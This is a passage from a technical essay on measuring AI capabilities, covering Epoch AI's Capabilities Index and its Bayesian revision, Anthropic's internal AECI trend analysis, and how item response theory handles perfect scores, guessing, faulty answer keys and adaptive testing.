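In the same September analysis, Epoch AI fitted one line to frontier models that reason at length before they answer and another to earlier frontier models that do not. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. This ratio is larger than the one in Ho and colleagues' data, but Epoch AI split the models by type instead of searching for a date. It also counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. In an earlier report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI had found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning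 models, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. Together, these results make a real acceleration in 2024 much more likely than the first detector could. The size of the acceleration is less certain, because comparing slopes assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at 125 as at 155.

### The Bayesian revision

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (November 2026), Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a new way of fitting the index that keeps the same response curve. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. It then uses the scores to narrow this range to a probability distribution for each ability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution. The 90% credible interval around it contains the true value with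 90% probability, if the statistical model and the priors are right.

This replaces some improvised measures of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues had set their error bars by changing one model's ability until the total error of the fit rose by 5%, which can't be directly interpreted as a probability. The bootstrap was an improvement, and the Bayesian version also allows direct comparisons between models. Each draw from the joint distribution includes an ability for every model, so the share of draws in which one model is ahead of another is the probability that it is more able. The published intervals can't give that probability. In the September data, the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) overlap almost completely, but some of the error moves both scores in the same direction and has little effect on the gap between them.

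A change to Epoch AI's rule for including models also bears directly on floors and ceilings. Epoch AI used to admit any model with at least four benchmark scores. It now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization, although a model that qualifies keeps its other scores. A weak model with ten scores of 0% would have passed the old rule but fails the new one.

Each benchmark now also has its own noise level, and the expected error shrinks as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, it is 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. Scores near 0% or 100% therefore have much more influence than under least squares.

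Epoch AI models this noise with a beta distribution, which does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. A perfect score should set only a lower limit on how far a model is above a benchmark. After the change, the fit treats it as a measured score of 99.9%, which one particular distance fits best.

That distance depends on where Epoch AI sets the limit. For one perfect score on a benchmark with known difficulty and the 10-point noise level above, a limit of 99.9% gives a best-fitting expected score of 98.8%, which has a logit of 4.4. A limit of 99.99% gives 99.3%, with a logit of 4.9. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, raising the limit this way would increase the model's estimated ability by 2.3 ECI points, about two months of frontier progress. The model's other scores would reduce this effect, but less so if many of them are also perfect.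 Within two weeks of the revision, Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, called AECI, in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic (2026) published the card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and revised it the next day to distinguish AECI clearly from Epoch AI's public index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private to Anthropic. Few results connect the private benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores.

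Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to AECI over time and dividing the second slope by the first. This avoids part of the comparability problem, because the ratio is the same on both scales if one is only a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Shifting doesn't change the slopes, and stretching multiplies both by the same factor. The ratio can still be wrong if the sparse connection distorts the distance between old and new models, or if the private benchmarks test different abilities.

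The trend line for Anthropic's earlier frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two* interprets the jump as half a year's progress in two months and raises the question of whether it marks the start of a faster trend.

The line was fitted to only eight models, and a slope that depends on one new model is very sensitive to error in that model's score. If Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, were exactly on the line, the rise between the two models would be about 8 points, or 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the earlier slope. An error of 2 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the new slope by 12 points a year.

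The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not continue the jump. It was about 1 point above the old line, within the usual scatter, according to Anthropic's figures as quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. One commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus. But the commenter allowed that Opus 4.7 might have learned from Mythos Preview's output, which may have kept Opus on its trend. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score can't show whether the frontier had accelerated.

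As a partial check, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the public index's existing trend. The results could disagree because they use different benchmarks, or because Anthropic's line covers only its own models while the public trend covers the whole field. Later releases in Epoch AI's September data do not suggest a new acceleration either. By August 13, 2026, no model in that data had passed Claude Fable 5, and the trend line was 2 points above that model's score.

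## All wrong or all right: what the answers cannot tell

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less precise near the ends of its scale than in the middle. Every test has this weakness, because an answer that was almost certain beforehand does little to narrow the estimate of ability. The usual measure of how much an answer narrows the estimate is its Fisher information.

### Information along the scale

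For an item scored right or wrong, the information at a given ability is the squared slope of the response curve divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the answer. The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), so the information is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

A Rasch item (a = 1) gives the most information, 0.25, when the chance of success is 50%. It gives 0.05 at a chance of 95% and 0.01 at 99%. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table applies this to 100 Rasch items of difficulty 0, except in the last column, which shows the standard error for 100 items with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4.

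| Ability θ | Expected score | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error with spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | almost 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | almost 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.47 | 0.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 51% | 0.55 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 3.3 | 91% | 1.30 |

Above an ability of about 3, each additional logit multiplies the standard error of the first test by about 1.6. Measuring a model of ability 5 with a standard error of 0.20 would take about 3,760 items of difficulty 0, or 100 items of difficulty 5. The same figures hold for weak models, with zero scores instead of perfect ones, except that guessing further reduces the information at the floor.

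*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off between the two tests, which is that items of varied difficulty measure a wider range of ability than items of equal difficulty, but less precisely. Spreading the difficulties raises the ceiling but does not remove it. Discrimination involves a similar trade-off. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information at its own difficulty as an item with a = 1, but only about a fifth as much 3 logits away.

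For whole benchmarks, the loss of precision also depends on how much scores scatter around the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an uncertainty of about 4 ECI points for a score of 95% on FrontierMath Tier 4, assuming the same scatter at every score. Real scores tend to scatter less near the ends of the score range. If the scatter shrinks as Epoch AI now assumes, the uncertainty would be only about 1.7 points, which is still more than twice the uncertainty at a score of 50%.

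### Perfect scores and unsolved items

The standard error of 1.23 at an ability of 5 is too small, because a model at that level has about an even chance of a perfect score, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability. The likelihood of 100 right answers is P¹⁰⁰, which is 16% for an ability of 4, 51% for 5 and 91% for 7, and keeps rising toward 100% without reaching a peak. Maximum likelihood picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, so its estimate after a perfect score is infinite.

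A perfect score sets a lower bound on ability. A model with an ability below 3.5 would get all 100 items right less than 5% of the time, so 3.5 is a 95% lower bound. A perfect score on 1,000 items raises the bound to 5.8. Neither result sets an upper bound, but a single mistake makes one possible. A model that gets 99 of 100 items right has an estimated ability of 4.6, with a standard error of 1.0.

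Conversely, when no model solves an item, the failures set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. Suppose 29 models with an ability of 0 all fail a Rasch item. If its difficulty were below 2.2, the chance that all 29 would fail is under 5%. A single failure by a model with an ability of 5 sets almost the same lower limit, 2.1, so strong models are far more useful than weak ones for placing hard items.

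Unsolved items are common on hard benchmarks. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analyzed 29 models' answers to part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. All 29 models failed the same 85 of the 513 items in that part, and these were dropped from the analysis. The remaining items gave the most information at an ability of −0.35, close to the level of most of the models, and much less above 0, where the strongest models were. Some of the dropped items may separate stronger models later, but nobody can calibrate them until a model solves them.

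The location of that peak is uncertain. If every model above some ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, so the item's discrimination has no finite estimate. With only 29 models, this can easily happen by chance. Sharma and colleagues capped discrimination at 5. An item at the cap gives up to 6.25 units of information, compared with about 0.56 for an item at their median discrimination of 1.49. A few very steep items can therefore determine where a test seems to measure best.

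### What software reports instead

Fitting programs handle these infinite values in several ways. Winsteps' *Extreme scores* explains that the program leaves out test-takers and items with perfect or zero scores while it estimates the rest. Dropping them can give others a perfect or zero score, and the program then drops those too.

Dropping models and items with all-wrong or all-right answers can remove all the data. Suppose four models take an easy, a medium and a hard item. The weakest model solves none, the next only the easy one, the third the easy and medium ones, and the strongest all three. The program first drops the weakest and strongest models. The other two both solved the easy item and both failed the hard one, so the program drops those items too. On the medium item, one of the two remaining models has a perfect score and the other a zero, so they are also dropped. The order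 of the four models is clear, but the answers don't determine any finite distance between them.

Winsteps still reports a finite ability for a perfect score. It first subtracts 0.3 points from the score, according to the manual page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, so 100 out of 100 becomes 99.7. The manual advises users to increase the adjustment by 0.1 if the extreme values look too far away in the output. On the 100-item test, that would lower the ability estimate from 5.8 to 5.5.

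*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* explains the reasoning behind such adjustments. Whoever gave the person the test must have thought it suitable, so a perfect score probably means an ability only slightly above the test's range. This reasoning is sensible for children who take the test for their own grade, but it is weaker for AI models, because developers often run new models on standard benchmarks long after the benchmarks have become too easy.

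Another approach corrects a bias in maximum likelihood, which tends to place test-takers too far from the middle of the scale. *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory* (Warm, 1989) derives a method that removes the largest part of this bias. With the Rasch curve, the method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test's information. Information falls to zero at both ends of the scale, so the product has a peak even when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability* (Partchev) notes that the estimates are finite in both cases. For equally hard items, the method has the same effect as adding half a right answer and half a wrong one.

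Bayesian methods multiply the likelihood by a prior to get the posterior. They report ability as either the most probable value under the posterior or the posterior mean. A penalty on the square of each ability works much like a normal prior centered on 0.

The table compares these methods on the 100-item test, for a model with 88 right answers and a model with 100.

| Method | Ability with 88 right | Ability with 100 right |
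|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.99 | infinite |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 (peak) | 1.83 | 3.36 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 3 (peak) | 1.97 | 5.16 |
| Weighted likelihood | 1.96 | 5.30 |
| Subtracting 0.3 points from a perfect score | 1.99 | 5.81 |
| Uniform prior from −50 to 50 (mean) | 2.03 | 27.6 |

With 88 right answers, all the methods agree to within 0.2 logits. With 100, the estimates from the two normal priors alone differ by 1.8 logits, a sixfold difference in the odds of success. Both priors are reasonable, since a standard deviation of 1 is the convention in school testing and 3 would suit a collection of models that ranges from very small to leading ones. The narrower prior puts the model's ability slightly below the 95% lower bound of 3.5, at a level where a perfect score would occur only 3% of the time. The model's answers are the same in each row,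 so the differences in the last column come entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

Even a very wide prior affects the result. All abilities well above 5 make the perfect score about equally likely, so the posterior mean under a uniform prior from −50 to 50 lies near the middle of the range from 5 to 50. Doubling the prior's range, to −100 to 100, would move the estimate from 27.6 to 52.6. Epoch AI uses the narrower of these priors for ability, in raw units that it later converts to ECI points, but its adjustment of perfect scores and its rule for including models prevent such results.

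Putting limits on the ability scale does not help either. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a person can do every task in the subject. It applies this scale to five items from the Law School Admission Test, which 298 of 1,000 people answered entirely correctly. Their ability was estimated as 0.67 using the posterior mean, 0.75 using the posterior's peak and 1.00 using maximum likelihood. The first two figures come from the same prior, so even the choice of how to summarize the posterior changes the estimate.

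A bounded scale can also hide how uncertain an ability estimate is. As ability approaches 1 on that scale, the standard error from the usual formula shrinks to zero, while on the logit scale it grows without limit. The answers contain the same information on either scale, but the bounded one compresses a wide range of high abilities into a narrow interval. The paper therefore recommends reporting the posterior's standard deviation instead, which was 0.18 for the people with perfect scores.

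### Scores on the flat part of the curve

The least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used is even less sensitive at the ends. If a model scores 100% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, raising its estimated ability from 5 to 6 reduces the squared error by only 0.00004, about 1/250 of the average squared error in their cross-validation. The model's estimated ability therefore depends on its other scores or the penalty on extreme values.

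Difficulty estimates have the same problem when a benchmark is too hard for nearly every model. For this reason, Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. To see how large the error could be, suppose the best model has an ability of 2.5 on their scale and solves 2 of the 43 problems on a new benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 5, roughly that of ARC-AGI in these units, its difficulty is 3.1. If the slope is 2, roughly that of WeirdML, its difficulty is 4.0. If the best models' ability rises by 0.55 units a year, they would score 50% after 1.1 years in the first case and 2.7 years in the second.

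A weaker model's score would do little to show which slope is right. A model 0.5 units below the best one would solve an average of 0.2 problems with the steep slope and 0.8 with the shallow one, so it could easily score zero in both cases. If the fitted slope is too shallow, the difficulty estimate will be too high, and forecasts based on that estimate will place progress on the benchmark too late.

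### Ceilings in simulated and real test results

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* tested whether its bounded scale could at least rank strong test-takers better than the usual scale. It simulated answers from the ordinary two-parameter curve, raising the average ability in three steps and keeping the items the same. It then ranked the top fifth of test-takers on each scale. The table shows the correlation between each ranking and the true order, where 1 is a perfect match.

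| Average ability | Perfect scores | Rank correlation, usual scale | Rank correlation, bounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 |

The ranking became much worse as the test became too easy, and the choice of scale made almost no difference. The number of distinct ability estimates in the top fifth fell from about 370 to 43 on both scales, because so many people answered every question correctly. The setup slightly favored the usual scale, because its curve was used to generate the answers.

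Education researchers have studied how ceilings affect "value-added" estimates, which compare students' test results with what their earlier scores would predict. School districts have judged teachers partly by these estimates. Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, used data from a large urban district and found that lower ceilings moved teachers' estimates closer to the average. Cory Koedel and Julian Betts had earlier found that ceilings had negligible effects across a wide range of severity, but changed the results significantly when tests were about as easy as minimum-competency exams. A moderate ceiling may therefore distort averages over many students very little. Comparisons of leading AI models are more vulnerable because they concern individual models, often the ones at the ceiling.

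In Resch and Isenberg's data, students who scored at the floor in one year scored at or near the bottom, on average, in other years, so floor scores were still useful. A score of zero is likewise good evidence that an AI model is weak at the tasks in a benchmark, but it doesn't show how weak.

### Two claims about saturated tests

Epoch AI introduced its index as "saturation-proof" because it allows comparisons even as individual benchmarks become saturated. That is a reasonable description as long as other benchmarks still separate the models. Suppose two models with abilities of 4 and 6 each take an easy test of difficulty 0 and a hard test of difficulty 5, with 100 items in each. Their expected scores are:

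| | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (θ = 4) | 98.2% | 26.9% | 62.6% |
| Stronger model (θ = 6) | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% |

Averaging the two scores cuts the gap between the models from 46 percentage points on the hard test to 24, but only because the easy test is saturated. Item response theory largely avoids this distortion because the easy test has little influence on its estimates. The hard test provides 92% of the information about the weaker model and 99% about the stronger one. The estimated gap is about 2 logits, with a standard error of 0.31.

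Another simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* supports this. The aim was to estimate the share of 25 items that each person would be expected to get right. When people took only 12 easy items, their raw scores were off by about 24 percentage points, while estimates from the usual and bounded scales were off by about 10.

A common scale can't separate two models when no available test does. Two models with abilities of 12 and 15 would both get perfect scores on both tests 91% of the time. In those cases every method would give them the same ability, even though the stronger model's odds of success on any item are 20 times the other's. Estimates from the scale can also be less accurate than raw scores. When very able people took all 25 items in the simulation, their raw scores missed the expected share by 5.4 percentage points. The estimates missed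 it by 6.8 points on the bounded scale and 9.4 on the usual one, because the priors pulled strong test-takers toward the average of a weaker group.

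## Guessing and faulty items: where the response curve really ends

The response curves used so far run from 0 to 1, but many AI tests have a higher floor or a lower ceiling. A model that picks at random among four options gets about a quarter right, and errors in the answer key lower the score of even a model that answers every question correctly.

### The three- and four-parameter curves

The three-parameter curve adds a lower asymptote c, the chance of success that very weak models approach:

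P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so σ(a(θ − b)) is the two-parameter curve. One interpretation is that the model solves the item with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right. If a four-option item's difficulty equals the model's ability and c is 25%, the chance of success is 25% + 75% × 0.5, or 62.5%.

The four-parameter curve adds an upper asymptote d, the chance of success that very strong models approach:

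P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced d to allow for able students who slip on easy questions.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that in AI tests, c may reflect prompting conventions, memorized answers or learned heuristics as well as the number of options. Marking refusals and badly formatted answers wrong can lower both ends of the curve. It lowers c if weak models can't follow the format, and d if strong models decline to answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports invalid responses separately, and counts a response as invalid if the model refuses, gives no recognizable option letter, gives several without choosing, or gives one that is not among the options.

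Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions also lower d. An item with a wrong key can have a ceiling near 0, because strong models almost never choose the keyed answer. If 5% of a benchmark's items are like this, its average score levels off at about 95%. An item that every model fails may be faulty or just difficult. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 models got wrong. Some asked for the "best" options without giving enough information to choose between them, but others required specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

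The same curves can describe whole benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a three-parameter curve for this. Ho and colleagues use a curve from 0 to 1, though they note that scores on four-option benchmarks typically start at 25% and errors can keep them below 100%.

### How the assumed ends move the estimates

If a model scores s on a set of equally hard items with a = 1, solving the four-parameter curve for its ability gives:

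θ − b = ln((s − c) / (d − s))

A model that scores 30% on four-option questions is 0.85 logits below the items' difficulty if the floor is 0, because ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85. If the floor is 25%, the model is 2.6 logits below, because ln(0.05 / 0.70) = −2.6.

At the upper end, a model that scores 94% is 2.8 logits above the items if the ceiling is 100%, because ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.8. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 95% and the model is 4.5 logits above the items, because ln(0.94 / 0.01) = 4.5. Each of these changes to the assumed floor or ceiling moves the estimate by 1.8 logits, a sixfold change in the odds of success.

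| Score | Floor 0%, ceiling 100% | Floor 25%, ceiling 100% | Floor 0%, ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −2.64 | −0.77 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.69 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.44 | 4.54 |

The assumed floor and ceiling therefore matter most for the weakest and strongest models, which the common scale was meant to place. They also change the gaps between models. For example, two models that score 80% and 94% are 1.4 logits apart if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.9 logits apart if it is 95%.

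Chance correction, a common remedy for guessing, replaces the score s with (s − c) / (1 − c). It turns 30% into 6.7%, whose logit is again −2.6. This removes the bias if c is right, but a score this close to chance gives only an imprecise estimate of the model's position. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for that position runs from −3.5 to −2.1 logits, compared with −1.0 to −0.7 if the floor were 0. With 100 questions, the interval for the score includes the chance level of 25%, so the interval for the position has no lower limit.

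Correcting for a ceiling requires an accurate estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. A model that scores 94% is 3.9 logits above the items if 4% of the keys are wrong and 5.2 logits above them if 5.5% are. If 6% are wrong, the model has reached the ceiling and its ability has no finite estimate.

School testing gave little reason to worry about d. Barton and Lord tried the four-parameter curve on four data sets. It raised the likelihood in only two of them and left students' ability estimates generally unchanged. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* reports that they had fixed the ceiling at 0.99 and 0.98. According to *Estimating three- and four-parameter MIRT models with importance-weighted sampling enhanced variational auto-encoder*, the curve was widely considered of only theoretical interest until researchers returned to it in the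 2000s. The ceiling matters in practice for AI models that score above 90%. A ceiling of 0.98 shifts the ability estimate by only 0.04 logits for a student who scores 50%, but by 0.4 for a model that scores 94%.

### The information that guessing destroys

Even when c is known exactly, guessing makes answers less informative, because a right answer may be luck. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss for exams in which people may use an AI assistant. A candidate who can't do a task may still pass it by submitting the assistant's answer, which works like a lucky guess.

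The derivation starts from Fisher information, the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P). Write F for the two-parameter curve, so that P = c + (1 − c)F. The slope is then (1 − c)aF(1 − F), and 1 − P is (1 − c)(1 − F). Substituting both gives:

I = a²F(1 − F) × (1 − c/P)

The first part is the information the item would give without guessing, so 1 − c/P is the share that remains. Where ability equals difficulty, P is (1 + c)/2 and the share is (1 − c)/(1 + c). With four options, the share is 0.75 / 1.25, or 60%, so a test needs about 1.7 times as many items to reach the same precision as it would without guessing. For weaker models, P is closer to c, so the share is smaller. The table shows how many times as many items a test needs.

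| θ − b (logits) | Ten options | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| −2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| −4 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 57 |

When a model's ability is 4 logits below the difficulty of the items on a 100-item test, guessing among four options raises the standard error of its ability estimate from 0.75 to 3.3 logits, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a much weaker model.

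Guessing also changes how much each right answer should count. The weight of a right answer is the item's discrimination a under the two-parameter curve and aF/P under the three-parameter curve. On a four-option item 4 logits above the model's ability, a right answer has 7% of the weight it would have without guessing.

Giving less weight to right answers on hard items can reorder models with similar scores. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored ten models on Brazil's university entrance exam, using the official three-parameter curves calibrated on human candidates. DeepSeek R1 got 75.4% of the questions right and GPT-4o 74.9%, but R1's estimated ability was 1.27 and GPT-4o's was 1.73. R1 was far ahead in mathematics, the hardest section (68% to 30%), and behind in the other three. The reduced weight may explain part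 of R1's lower estimate, though differences in item discrimination could also contribute.

### Why c and d are hard to estimate

Only models with abilities far below an item's difficulty show where the lower end of its curve levels off. For example, a model with an ability between 1 and 4 has nearly the same chance of success on a four-option item with c = 0.25, a = 1 and b = 0 as on an item with no guessing, a = 0.97 and b = −0.40. The chances differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, so no realistic number of such models would be enough to distinguish the items. A model with an ability of −3, however, has a 29% chance on the first item and a 7% chance on the second.

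The same problem occurs at the ceiling. For models with abilities between −4 and −1, an item with d = 0.75, a = 1 and b = 0 has almost the same response curve as one with d = 1, a = 0.97 and b = 0.40. At an ability of 3, however, the chances of a correct answer are 71% and 93%. If a benchmark is too hard for current models, we therefore can't estimate its ceiling from their responses, and c and d are least certain on the tests where the scale depends on them most.

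Winsteps' *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No* warns that estimates of c and d may be poor when data are sparse near the ends, and notes that many analysts supply a value instead of estimating one. Another compromise is to estimate one c for all the items, as *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* did after separate values proved hard to fit. Evaluators can also measure a floor directly. Before using an item, Peh and colleagues run the easiest no-skill strategies on it many times. If a strategy fails 29 times out of 29, its success rate is below 10% with 95% confidence.

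Setting the guessing parameter c to one divided by the number of options is simple but often wrong, because weak models can score below chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), the small model Mathstral scored 21.9% on questions where random guessing would average 28%. With a floor of 28%, no ability value predicts a score that low.

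Invalid answers are one possible cause of below-chance scores. If a fifth of a model's responses are unreadable and it picks the rest at random from four options, it scores 20% on average instead of 25%. Another possible cause is that test writers design wrong options to be tempting. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* gives this kind of explanation for people: choosing an option involves some judgment, and poor judgment can do worse than chance.

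The floor can also differ between models on the same item, which a single c per item can't represent. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model its own guessing pattern, such as a preference for certain answer positions, which takes over when an item is too hard for that model.

Fei and colleagues also compared the standard curves on 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice items. Log-loss, which penalizes a curve for giving a low probability to what actually happened, was 0.391 with two parameters, 0.384 with three and 0.385 with four on answers left out of the fit. Other papers report mixed results for c. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a better fit with three parameters than with two on most parts of its benchmarks, while *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found a consistent advantage on only some. These averages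 are weak evidence about the ends of the scale, since a correction that matters for a few models near the floor or ceiling barely changes the average over all answers.

### Detecting wrong answer keys

When an item's answer key is wrong, stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses this pattern to find mislabelled items. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, ranging from one with 0.8 billion parameters to leading systems. To avoid near-duplicates, they left out models whose right and wrong answers were too similar to another model's.

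The models answered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three were factual tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other four asked which of several AI responses was best. Land and Bikel removed items with tied or invalid majority answers and items on which all the generative models agreed, which left 19,164. Their method has two stages:

1. They estimate each model's ability from 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly tend to do better. At this stage they fix c at chance and d at 1.
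2. They hold the abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1 the curve rises toward certain success, and with d = 0 it falls toward certain failure. The indicator is the average log-likelihood per model of the falling curve minus that of the rising one. A positive value flags the item.

For example, if the weaker half of the models match the answer key and the stronger half do not, a steep falling curve fits almost perfectly. The best rising curve is nearly flat at 50%, so the indicator is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Real mislabelled items are less clear-cut, and several of the paper's examples have values between 0.12 and 0.16.

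Land and Bikel force the ceiling d to 0 or 1 because a free estimate of d ranks items poorly. The free estimate was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, and it can be misleading. It was 0.73 for one mislabelled item, which looks only mildly suspicious, but comparing d = 0 with d = 1 flagged the item.

Among the 200 items with the highest values, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside those where the best answer was a matter of taste. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them gave 91.5%, and ranking by the free estimate of d gave 87%. Most of the evidence thus comes from strong models disagreeing with the labels, and the forced comparison makes the ranking more accurate.

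GPT-5.4 labeled the items for this check after reading other models' arguments for and against each answer key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but errors that strong models share would still count as correct detections. The method also needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

Land and Bikel tried several constraints on the second stage, and fixing c at chance hurt most. This is probably because a wrong key is often a mistake that weak models make, so they choose it more often than chance. A falling curve that has to start at 25% can't fit that pattern.

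In total, the method flagged 874 items, or about 5%, and 81% of these were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Of the unflagged items, 3%, or roughly 550, had one of these faults, so the method found little more than half of the faulty items. The flagged share ranged from under 1% on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks to 32% on one set of chat comparisons, so no single value of d would suit every dataset.

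A model that has learned incorrect answer keys can score above the ceiling that faulty items set for other models, and its estimated ability will be too high. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores the quality of other models' responses, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time on the comparison benchmarks, while similar models agreed 38% of the time. It may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to it.

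### Repairing items or modelling their faults

Supporters of the Rasch curve have long objected to adding parameters for guessing and wrong keys. They treat unexpected answers as a sign that an item needs repair. For wrong keys, the arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a model's ability is 4 logits above the difficulty of a 100-item test, and five unidentified items have wrong keys. The standard error of its ability estimate is 1.5 logits, even if the analyst knows that the ceiling is 95%. Removing the five items reduces the standard error to 0.77, because each remaining mistake is again evidence about the model's ability.

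The two-parameter curve offers a partial substitute, since it tends to give faulty items low discrimination and therefore little weight. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many of its low-discrimination items were mislabelled. But low discrimination can have other causes, and these items still count toward the benchmark's raw score.

Automatic removal is also risky, because it can delete valid items that strong models fail. Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items in Land and Bikel's fit were flagged, although experts had written and checked them. On these items, weak models answered almost at random while stronger models converged on a plausible wrong option. An item with a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. Deleting a valid item would raise the scores of the models that chose the wrong option. Land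 and Bikel therefore list the flagged items for review and leave the decision to someone who can check the answers.

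## Getting usable answers from models at the floor and the ceiling

Removing faulty items and correcting the response curve make better use of existing answers, but neither adds information about a model that gets every item wrong or every item right. For such a model, evaluators have to collect new data. They can choose or write items nearer the model's level, run the model many times on the same item, grade its answers more finely, or measure something other than test answers. The need for such data is growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

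### Choosing items near a model's ability

An adaptive test gives each model items near its own ability, where answers are most informative. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* borrows the method from computerized school tests. It works as follows:

1. Fit a two-parameter curve to every item in a benchmark, using the answers of 102 language models.
2. Give the new model a fixed first item and estimate its ability from the answer. A prior keeps the estimate finite while all the answers are right or all are wrong.
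3. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the estimated ability, and give the model the item with the most.
4. Update the ability estimate, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has answered a set number of items.

The model's score is its final ability estimate. Its percentage right would be meaningless, because models of different ability take different items.

The paper tested this on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. The early ones are close to random and the late ones are much better, so no fixed set of items suits them all. The paper used 61 to 94 checkpoints per model and six benchmarks, including MMLU, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, another commonsense test. It compared adaptive testing with random selection,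 and scored the random items both as a percentage and as an ability estimate. These are the results with 100 items per benchmark:

| | Random items, percentage right | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
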